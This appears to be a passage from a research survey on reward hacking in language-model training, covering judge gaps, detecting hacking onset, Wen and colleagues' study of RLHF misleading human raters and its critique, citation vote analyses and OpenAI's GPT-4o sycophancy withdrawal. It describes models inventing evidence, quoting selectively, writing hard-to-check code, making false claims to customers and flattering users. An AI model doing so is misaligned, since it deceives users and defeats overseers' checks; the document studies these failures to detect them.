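An alarm set to go off whenever the judge passes more attempts than the rules would go off at the first step for SeekJudge, the team's own judge, and never for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was so strict at the start that its pass rate could rise for the whole run and still stay below that of the rules. Yet the rules did not confirm 2.9 of the 7.9 points by which its pass rate rose, or 37%. The unconfirmed share was 31% for SeekJudge and 83% for CUAJudge. The change in the gap is a better measure of what happened during training than its level, which mostly reflects how strict the judge was beforehand.

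A small change is not enough to make a judge useful, though. The model completed 25.6% of unseen test tasks after training with OS-Themis as the source of reward, compared with 25.1% with CUAJudge and 31.6% with SeekJudge. The true pass rate on the training tasks had also risen by almost the same amount under OS-Themis and CUAJudge, about five points. A strict judge may be hard to exploit and still give the model little to learn from, so a developer has to look at the gold score as well as the gap.

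Wan and colleagues also trained models with the rules as the reward. Because the rules were then both the reward and the gold judge, the gap was zero at every step, even if the model had learned to exploit mistakes in the rules. On the training tasks, these models passed the rules 56.2% of the time, against 48.9% for models trained with SeekJudge. On the test tasks they did no better, passing 30.2% of the time against 31.6%, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. A gold judge has to be kept out of the reward, because otherwise it cannot expose hacking.

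### Finding the step at which hacking starts

Many developers have no gold curve and must find the turning point in the training log. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is possible, using runs with a known flaw built into the reward. A model judge scored each answer against a checklist, and a second judge added 0.5 points if the answer contained a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with one feature at a time, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

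Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it from 42.8 to 47.4.

The team set the onset of hacking at the first step where two conditions held. The average bonus had to reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 points, so roughly 16% to 24% of answers earned it. The share of the highest-scoring answers containing the feature also had to reach a threshold between 15% and 30%. The team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. In four runs, all the results fell within 14 steps of each other, but in one of the runs with the three-part format they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

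Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It generally began earlier for features that good answers already tended to contain, probably because training reinforced those features along with the answers. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, and in both runs that rewarded self-praise, hacking started only after step 450. If the same pattern holds for citations, a model could learn early to add more of them than its claims need, because well-sourced answers often have many.

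The detectors received the prompts, the answers, the checklists and the total score at each step, but not the score's breakdown into quality and bonus. The most accurate detector was an agent the team designed for this purpose. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down the step at which it spreads. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The run with the widest range of plausible onsets accounted for 82 of those steps, though the estimate for that run fell inside the range.

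Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, did worse with all four models the team tried. Its total error ranged from 198 to 420 steps, and one estimate was 302 steps too early. Simpler monitors read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They missed three of the six runs, with or without access to the score. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when many checkpoints are compared.

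These results overstate how well a developer could expect the detectors to work during a live run. The detectors read complete logs, so they could compare the start of a run with its end, which a live monitor would not yet have seen. All six runs contained hacking, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The shortcuts were also ones that a program can count. A quotation that misleads because the source's next paragraph qualifies it has no special wording or format, so nothing in the log would reveal the problem unless the log included the source.

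### Stronger models without expert knowledge or sources

The gold judges in most of these studies are models. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench-Hard, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the answers met them. Its advantage over GPT-4o-mini is general ability, which may not help with a claim that takes specialist knowledge to refute.

Few of the tasks involve citations. Some ResearchQA criteria require them, but in Yang and colleagues' runs the gold judge marked these criteria as met less than 1% of the time, with or without dropout. These rates are too close to zero to show whether training made citations better or worse.

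The closest parallel is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse dangerous ones. A larger model compared their answers with those from before reinforcement learning. When the reward checked the answer against a reference, the larger model classed 25.5% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking. When the reward also gave points for visual evidence, which a program checked by looking for keywords, that share rose to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions, it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The keyword check had rewarded the model for mentioning things even if it hadn't looked for them.

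Replacing the keyword check with a model that judged whether the evidence matched the image reduced hacking on chart questions. But the same model served elsewhere as the independent evaluator, so its scores are not an independent check on these runs.

Yao and colleagues also propose a measure that developers could apply to citations. It is the share of failures among the new answers to questions on which training raised the proxy score. In several settings this share was higher than the failure rate among all answers, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad answers. The team concludes that training created new failures. The measure does not quite establish that, because it also counts cases where the earlier answer was already a failure and the new one is only slightly more pleasing to the proxy judge. Comparing gold verdicts on the earlier and new answers would separate new failures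 from existing ones.

Curves that rise together are weaker evidence than curves that separate, because if both judges miss the same fault, a model can exploit it without opening a gap between their scores. Two judge models that see only the quoted passage have the same blind spot as GopherCite's raters, even if one model is much stronger than the other. To catch a quotation taken out of context, the gold judge needs the full source and enough knowledge of the subject to notice what the quotation leaves out.

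## Human raters tested against gold labels before and after training

A second model can stand in for experts, but only an experiment with people can show whether training makes answers more misleading to people. Wen and colleagues hired human raters to judge answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning, then compared the raters' verdicts with gold labels from untimed readers and unit tests. They presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Later that year, a team that reran part of the code argued that faults in the training setup had produced much of the effect.

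### Two tasks, with a time limit for raters

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average, and each test ran the program on one input and compared the output with the expected result.

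The team trained Llama-2-7B separately with two rewards for the reading task. The task-specific reward model imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier reading experiment. The general reward model learned from 38,716 preferences recorded on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, DeepSeek-Coder-7B earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest unit tests. This rule was based on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

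For the main study, the team hired 45 freelancers for the reading task and 20 students for the programming task, gave each person ten practice items, and kept 35 freelancers and 10 students. It dropped people who agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted what looked like ChatGPT output. The rest judged answers to 250 sampled questions per task and earned more money for correct verdicts.

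Raters on the reading task had the full passage and three minutes, enough time to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the code on their own inputs. An answer counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident that it was correct, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

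| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose own error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so the approval-support gap, using correctness as the gold label, widened by about as much as approval rose.

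The false positive rates cover only the questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, about 100 per comparison. With samples of that size, each rate has a standard error of about five points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Reduced effort is also an unlikely explanation, at least for programming. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, but this is weaker evidence because the limit may have hidden a difference in how much time they needed.

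The team also trained the models directly on the gold labels and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were often so unconvincing that raters chose "not sure". How persuasive reinforcement learning made wrong answers therefore depended on what it rewarded.

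### Splitting the rise without the matched rate

The split of approval described earlier uses the false positive rate among all wrong answers at each checkpoint, so the rates in the table cannot be substituted into it directly.

The approval and error rates offer another route, because both cover the full set of questions. An approved wrong answer counts towards approval and towards errors, while an approved right answer counts only towards approval. With *E* for the error rate and the other letters as before,

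A + E = s + 2(1 − s)·f

If correctness, *s*, stays the same, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved rises by half the sum of the increases in *A* and *E*. The share that are right and approved changes by half the difference between those two increases.

Under the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 points, and approved right answers fell by 4.8. The rise in false approvals was therefore larger than the whole increase in approval, and raters also rejected more right answers. Under the general reward, approved wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approved right answers by 1.0. In programming, approved wrong answers rose by about 14 points and approved right answers hardly changed. These figures assume that correctness did not change. If it rose by a point, the change in approved wrong answers would be half a point lower in each case, and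 the change in approved right answers half a point higher.

About half of the reading answers were correct, so 1 − 2*E* roughly estimates *t* − *f*, the measure of how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. The two are equal when exactly half are correct. With training, the estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.04 under the general reward and from 0.14 to −0.17 under the task-specific reward, where raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones. The error rates have standard errors of at least three points, so the estimates have standard errors of at least 0.06. Still, raters with the story in front of them had lost most or all of their ability to judge the trained model's answers.

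### Invented evidence, selective quotation and unreadable code

Wen and colleagues compared the raters' written explanations of their verdicts with the model's answers. The model invented evidence for its answers before and after training. Raters often dismissed this evidence as irrelevant or nonsense before training, but found it much more convincing afterward. In one example, about open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and backed it with quotations full of economic statistics, which the team classed as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

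Genuine quotations could also mislead raters. In one question, the model had to identify the Belphins in a science fiction story. The correct answer was robots, but both before and after training the model chose "an alien race" and quoted fragments of the story. A rater noticed that the fragments quoted before training did not support the answer, but those quoted after training were approved for providing "the evidence needed".

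Training also made the arguments more consistent. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject it. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty inferences were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the rater caught the error only in the starting model's clearer code. These examples help explain the higher false positive rates but do not show how common each fault was.

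### A model that could not see most of the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on it and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. Their training curves looked much like the original ones, with the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But in repeated runs, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

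If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always picks the same letter is right half the time, regardless of the quality of its arguments. So correctness may have stayed flat in this setting because the model had started picking the same letter every time.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code. Before the model received a story, the software cut it to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama-2-7B can accept 4,096 tokens, so its own limit explains only part of the cut. They then asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still settled the question, and it judged that roughly 86% to 88% of the questions were no longer settled. If a model answers the remaining 12% to 14% correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is at most 56% or 57%. The original model started at about 52%.

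The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could learn which arguments tend to sound right, but it could not tell an invented quotation from a genuine one. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. Readers therefore could not have worked out from the table which models received any of the story.

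Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer inputs, and asked it to reason before answering. Their new instructions described a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward rose with it.

### What the failed replication leaves unexplained

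Because the repair changed several things at once, the team ran another test. It kept the new model and instructions but restored the shortened stories and the reward model that could not see the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But reward no longer rose as accuracy fell, so truncation alone does not explain the original result. The older model or the older instructions must have contributed, and the team did not test them separately. One run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the team had a small academic budget.

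The test also used a narrow definition of reward hacking that required accuracy to fall, but a proxy reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is reward hacking too. Only human raters could show whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. The task-specific reward model was not given the story either, so the same objection applies to it. The case against the programming result is weaker. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. But the starting model already solved roughly 35% of the problems, so it was well able to write correct programs. Chandna and colleagues themselves would be somewhat surprised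 if these limits explained most of the effect in programming.

### The reply from the original team

In its reply, printed with the December 2025 version of the critique, the original team treated the flawed reward models as part of the design. It meant the study as a "model organism", a failure that researchers create to examine it. The team had not told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception, or rewarded them for deceiving the human raters. It argued that a reward model's flaws differ enough from those of human raters that misleading people counts as unintended.

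According to the reply on truncation, popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Leaving out the story was supposed to simulate raters who have no time to check a long source.

The point about limited access has some force for citation systems. GopherCite's raters and reward model received a quoted passage without the page around it, and a judge with even less access is an extreme version of that setup. However, the people Wen and colleagues tested had the story for three minutes, so the reward model was a poor imitation of them and gave the model in training less incentive to quote honestly than they would have. The defense of truncation is even weaker. Short inputs may be common, but a developer who knew that the input seldom contained the answer would normally fix this before training.

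The critique does not undermine the human measurements. Raters approved more of the models' wrong answers after training. It is worrying in itself that training against a reward model with no access to the source produced arguments that misled raters who had access to it.

The claim that this happens under a standard, well-built pipeline does not hold up for the reading task. The size of the effect there is also a poor guide to what a developer should expect when the model can see its evidence. The repaired run shows that accuracy can improve a great deal with that access, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong at 72% accuracy, and it remains unknown whether those answers became more persuasive.

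### Checking that a supported answer was attainable

When approval rises during training but support does not, the model may have had good evidence and not used it, or it may have had none. These cases look the same in the data, but only in the first did training favor persuasion over a supported answer the model could have given. Someone therefore needs to check that the model could have written a supported answer before a developer interprets the gap as persuasion.

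Experts can check a sample of the exact inputs the model received, after any software has shortened them, and decide whether each contains enough material for a supported answer to its question. They should also check the judge's input by asking whether a careful reader who saw nothing else could tell a supported answer from an unsupported one. In the disputed reading task, the model's input would have failed this check for most questions, and the reward model's input would have failed for nearly all.

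Counting the model's answers would have raised suspicion even sooner. The starting model chose B 88.5% of the time when given two options, so its answers plainly weren't based on a close reading of the text. In a citation system, a similar sign might be the same few websites appearing under unrelated questions.

Training on gold labels, as Wen and colleagues did in a further check, takes more resources. If correctness rises, the task left some room for improvement. It did rise on the reading task, so if that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have found some useful clues, perhaps in the wording of the questions and answers. But a model can choose the right letter without having read the passage that supports the answer, and then it can't honestly quote that passage.

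The gap is most informative when developers calculate it separately for questions that pass the check and questions that fail it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions fail, and approval of the answers to those 400 rises from 40% to 60%. That rise alone adds eight points to overall approval. It shows that the system has become more convincing when it lacks evidence, which matters to users because searches often return nothing that settles a question. The system may still use good evidence when it has some.

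When a question fails the check, the right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient. The model in Wen and colleagues' reading task could not do this because it had to choose A or B and defend its choice. If a system may decline to answer, and raters reward it for declining when the sources are insufficient, it can earn approval honestly on every question.

### A shopping assistant that knew the facts

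A later human study avoids the problem of the model lacking information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could always see a table of three products with their prices and features. The customer could not see the table and had to ask. The assistant could therefore always answer truthfully, even if only to say that no product met the customer's requirement or that the table did not specify the feature.

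The team trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on the preferences of a larger model that played the customer. For one version, the simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, while for the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other in ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

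| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

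The two assistants' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one assistant left its customers much worse off. Both versions had already been trained, so the human study does not measure change from a starting point. The assistants' replies were also written in advance, so the results rest on ten scenarios, not 200 independent conversations.

Liang and colleagues tracked training only with simulated customers, whose immediate satisfaction rose while utility fell. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* likewise found that satisfaction and misleading language both increased after RLHF in a marketplace setting. In these experiments, the assistant had the facts but learned to make false claims because the customer who supplied the reward could not see those facts. Giving the model better evidence is therefore not always enough, and the judge may need access to it too.

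### Correct solutions that raters cannot follow

The human study with the most checkpoints came out a few months before Wen and colleagues' work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution, which came from the starting model or from the model after 3,000 or 7,000 training steps.

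The model solved more problems as training went on, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. The solutions had grown longer, often working through the same problem in several ways, and many later ones were close to unintelligible. An imperfect judge cannot explain this decline because the reward was a gold label, but the reward did not require the model to make its reasoning easy to check. Wen and colleagues' models similarly wrote unconvincing arguments when they were rewarded only for choosing the correct answer.

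The approval-support gap can hide this kind of decline, because the gap shrinks when raters reject more good answers. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy but not separate rates for right and wrong solutions, so their results do not show which kind of error increased.

To keep solutions readable, the team trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The team repeated this for several rounds, each time training the verifier from scratch on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

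The contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The helpful prover was more readable than the model trained for correctness alone, but it solved fewer problems.

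## User and expert votes on answers with citations

The human studies described above used small sets of answers from models trained for an experiment. Websites that ask people to compare two answers have collected thousands of votes, and researchers have used these votes to estimate how much a source's support for a claim affects which answer people prefer. The estimates matter for training because developers fit reward models to such votes. If voters favor answers with more citations whether or not the sources back the claims, a reward model fitted to their votes will score answers higher for useless citations.

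### The comparison model

Search Arena was a section of the Chatbot Arena website for AI systems that search the web. Visitors could vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own question. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 12,000 of these votes from March to May 2025.

They used the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the formula behind GopherCite's reward model. Each system has a fixed strength β, and the difference between two strengths predicts which system wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, adds measured differences between the answers:

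P(voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)))

If the feature is the number of citations, *z* is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts and rescaled to a common unit. The division makes the difference proportional, so when the feature is length, a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. Fitting the model to the votes gives γ, the weight of the feature. The formula must include the strengths β because a system that wins for other reasons may also cite a lot.

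If the unit is one standard deviation, a weight of 0.29 means that an answer one standard deviation higher on the feature beats an otherwise equal answer 57% of the time. In Search Arena, the weight was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

### Irrelevant citations and votes in Search Arena

To find out whether support mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of request and downloaded the cited pages. They dropped conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, which left 780. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims with their citations, compared every claim with the cited page, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Experts checked some of the labels.

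The comparison model then included the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations as separate features. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The two weights can be rewritten as one weight for the number of citations and another for their support. With S and I for the differences in supporting and irrelevant citations,

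γ_S·S + γ_I·I = ½(γ_S + γ_I)·(S + I) + ½(γ_S − γ_I)·(S − I)

The weight on the number of citations is then 0.28, and the weight on support is 0.01. This split is approximate because the original weights apply to rescaled differences, not to individual citations. If the number of irrelevant citations varies less between answers than the number of supporting ones, one irrelevant citation may even count for more than one supporting citation.

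Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but that is a little too strong for a sample of 780 conversations. Each weight has a standard error of at least 0.07, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.10, so the analysis could have missed a moderate preference for supporting citations among voters.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 1,534 comparisons from the same votes in which both answers cited news outlets, controlling for length and number of citations. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets was significantly associated with the votes. However, low-quality outlets were rare, so voters had few chances to penalize them, and an article from a reputable outlet can still fail to support the claim it is cited for.

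### Researchers' votes in SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to questions about scientific literature. After an hour of training, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast most or all of the votes. The team sampled 3,000 votes and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, label the citations. The team then merged the irrelevant and contradicting citations into one group.

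| Weight in the comparison model | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | merged with irrelevant |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Here the same split gives the number of citations a weight of almost zero and their support a weight of about 0.15. Researchers tended to prefer answers with properly supported citations, and extra unsupported citations were associated with fewer votes.

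In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues returned to these votes and analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter preferred one. Their regression lets the baseline and the effect of each feature vary between groups, such as subjects or pairs of models. It controls for length and for how much of each answer's content is missing from the other.

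An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's citations was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. Length made no significant difference, while unique content added 4.2 points.

The preference for fewer citations was measured with diversity held fixed, so it is largely a preference for citing the same sources less often. Hou and colleagues measure diversity as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each source's share of the citations in the answer. An answer that cites four papers has a diversity of 2 whether it cites each of them once or three times. Citing a new paper raises both the number of citations and diversity, and the net effect depends on how much each one changes. This may also partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found a small positive weight for the number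 of citations, since their analysis did not separate it from diversity.

The reanalysis does not include support as a feature, so it neither confirms nor weakens the finding that researchers prefer supported citations.

### Explanations for the conflict

Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher may notice that a paper is irrelevant to a claim, whereas a visitor to Search Arena may know nothing about the subject. Careless voting is less likely, because random votes would pull both weights towards zero, and neither is close to zero in Search Arena. In a small check, experts agreed with Search Arena's users on 68% of votes, excluding ties, while in SciArena a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time. But the experts in the Search Arena check had to guess what a stranger wanted from the answer, so the lower figure does not show that the users were poorer judges.

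Access to sources is hard to separate from expertise. SciArena's voters had access to the cited papers, and Search Arena's users could often open the cited web pages, but the regressions don't measure whether voters opened these sources. The researchers who voted in SciArena may have read the sources, recognized the papers from memory, or judged by how well the surrounding text was written.

In SciArena, both models also received the same 30 passages. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search, and a system that found more useful material may also have cited more sources, including irrelevant ones. Voters may therefore have preferred answers with more citations because the search behind them was better.

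The type of question does not explain the conflict well. In Search Arena, the number of citations had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. SciArena's questions mostly ask for explanations of concepts, the state of a field or its open challenges, which are closer to analysis. The number of citations should therefore have mattered more in SciArena, but it mattered much less. A scholarly subject does not always remove the effect either. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews when one answer had far fewer than the other.

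The labels may account for more of the similarity between the weights for supporting and irrelevant citations. Gemini had no category for partial support, and its instructions reserved "irrelevant" for claims completely unrelated to the page. But when Miroyan and colleagues inspected the irrelevant cases, they found some claims that deviated only subtly from the source. A voter who accepts one of these has made a smaller mistake than one who accepts an unrelated page. Labelling errors would also make the two weights more alike, and random labels would make them nearly equal no matter what the voters valued.

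SciArena merges contradicting and irrelevant citations into one category, so the category's negative weight could come entirely from researchers who punished contradictions severely and ignored irrelevant citations. Contradictions would have to be fairly common or penalized very heavily to explain the whole effect, but the merged figure is consistent with that.

The studies also have weak controls for length and content. Long answers contain more claims, so they tend to have more citations of every kind, and Search Arena's users liked long answers. Neither team describes a control for length in its regression on support, so the weight of 0.27 on irrelevant citations may partly reflect a preference for length. This was less of a problem for SciArena, because its voters cared less about length and the team removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from every answer.

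The differences in voters and in search seem the most likely causes of the contrast, and labels and length seem to exaggerate it. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

### What a regression on votes cannot show

Nobody assigned the citations at random, so answers with different citations also differ in other ways. A model that supports its claims may also write clearly, and if voters reward only the clear writing, support will still have a positive weight. SciArena's result could therefore have occurred even if the researchers who voted never opened a paper. Similarly, Search Arena's users may have preferred thorough answers that happened to contain irrelevant citations, and Miroyan and colleagues call their own Search Arena analysis "purely correlational". LMSYS gives a similar warning about length, since an answer that reasons step by step may be both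 longer and better.

Voting for an answer also differs from approving it. Someone can notice a bad citation and still prefer the answer because it solves their problem, so we can't infer the true and false positive rates from the weights.

Random assignment removes the first problem, and researchers have used it to study how citations affect trust. Hou and colleagues did something similar with model judges. In each of 169 pairs of answers from ResearchQA, they altered the reference list of one randomly chosen answer without changing its text. Four open-weight models then judged each pair without access to the sources.

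Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the models' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Shuffling the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for just two models. Wrong past years reduced the preference more than future years did, although a future publication date is plainly impossible. The models reacted to how the references looked, but that doesn't show they judged whether the references were valid.

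On the original SciArena answers, the same four models gave more weight to diversity than people did, at 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation compared with 1.8 for people. Skywork, which its developers had trained to judge answers, penalized a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, while two of the other models showed no significant effect. The three models other than Skywork favored longer answers, and people did not. On ResearchQA, people applied a penalty of about 10 points to answers whose citations and reference lists did not match, and the models showed no comparable penalty.

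A developer who replaces human voters with a model judge may therefore change which citations the reward favors. Training against a judge that favors diversity could have much the same effect as *DEEPRUBRIC*'s explicit reward for spreading citations evenly. Hou and colleagues point out that a model judge can learn to rely on a feature even if it doesn't cause human preferences. Suppose irrelevant citations win votes only because thorough answers contain more of them. A reward model fitted to those votes may still give points for irrelevant citations, and reinforcement learning can then add them without making the answers more thorough.

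### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's account is a rare description by a developer of how user approval contributed to both the reward and the decision to release a model, though it concerns sycophancy rather than citations.

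According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

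Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

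OpenAI released the model despite the experts' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B tests were weak evidence because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. OpenAI does not state this reason explicitly. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on such a test whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Using a gold judge that also supplies the reward creates the same problem. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had no agreed way to quantify their impressions.

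*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. The account gives no scores, and the update changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the user feedback. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

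### Repeating the regression at each checkpoint

The vote studies describe preferences at a single point in time. A developer could run the same regression at several checkpoints to see whether raters' preferences depend less on support as training continues.

At each checkpoint, the model would write two answers to every held-out question. Raters would pick the better answer under their usual limits, while experts, or a model whose labels experts have checked, would count its supported and unsupported citations. Because both answers come from the same checkpoint, the strengths β cancel and the regression becomes

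log-odds(rater prefers A) = γ_S·ΔS + γ_U·ΔU + γ_L·ΔL

where ΔS, ΔU and ΔL are the differences in supported citations, unsupported citations and length. Other features, such as the amount of unique content, can enter in the same way. Comparing answers from the same checkpoint also suits GRPO, which makes the same kind of comparison during training. If support has little weight in the reward for such pairs, training does little to encourage it.

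The developer should measure ΔS in plain counts, or on the same scale at every checkpoint. Suppose each supported citation always adds 0.10 to the log-odds. If the standard deviation of ΔS falls from 3 citations early in training to 1.5 later because the answers have become more alike, the weight per standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though the raters have not changed.

When γ_S falls on a fixed scale, differences in support predict raters' choices less strongly, but support itself has not necessarily fallen. Unsupported citations may have become harder to recognize, or other differences between the answers, such as tone, may matter more. The weight on unsupported citations, γ_U, helps to separate these cases. If γ_S falls while γ_U rises towards it, raters are probably losing the ability to tell supported citations from unsupported ones. If both shrink towards zero in proportion,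 either citations of both kinds matter less to raters' choices or raters have become less consistent.

The most worrying pattern would be a positive and rising γ_U while unsupported citations per answer also increase. Training would then be producing more citations that raters reward and experts reject. A low γ_S with a high and steady share of supported citations is less alarming, but raters would do little to stop a later decline in that share.

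Developers can run the same regression on the proxy judge's scores for the same answers. If γ_U is positive for the judge and negative for the raters, changing the judge may fix the problem. If it is positive for both, the raters have the same flaw as the judge.

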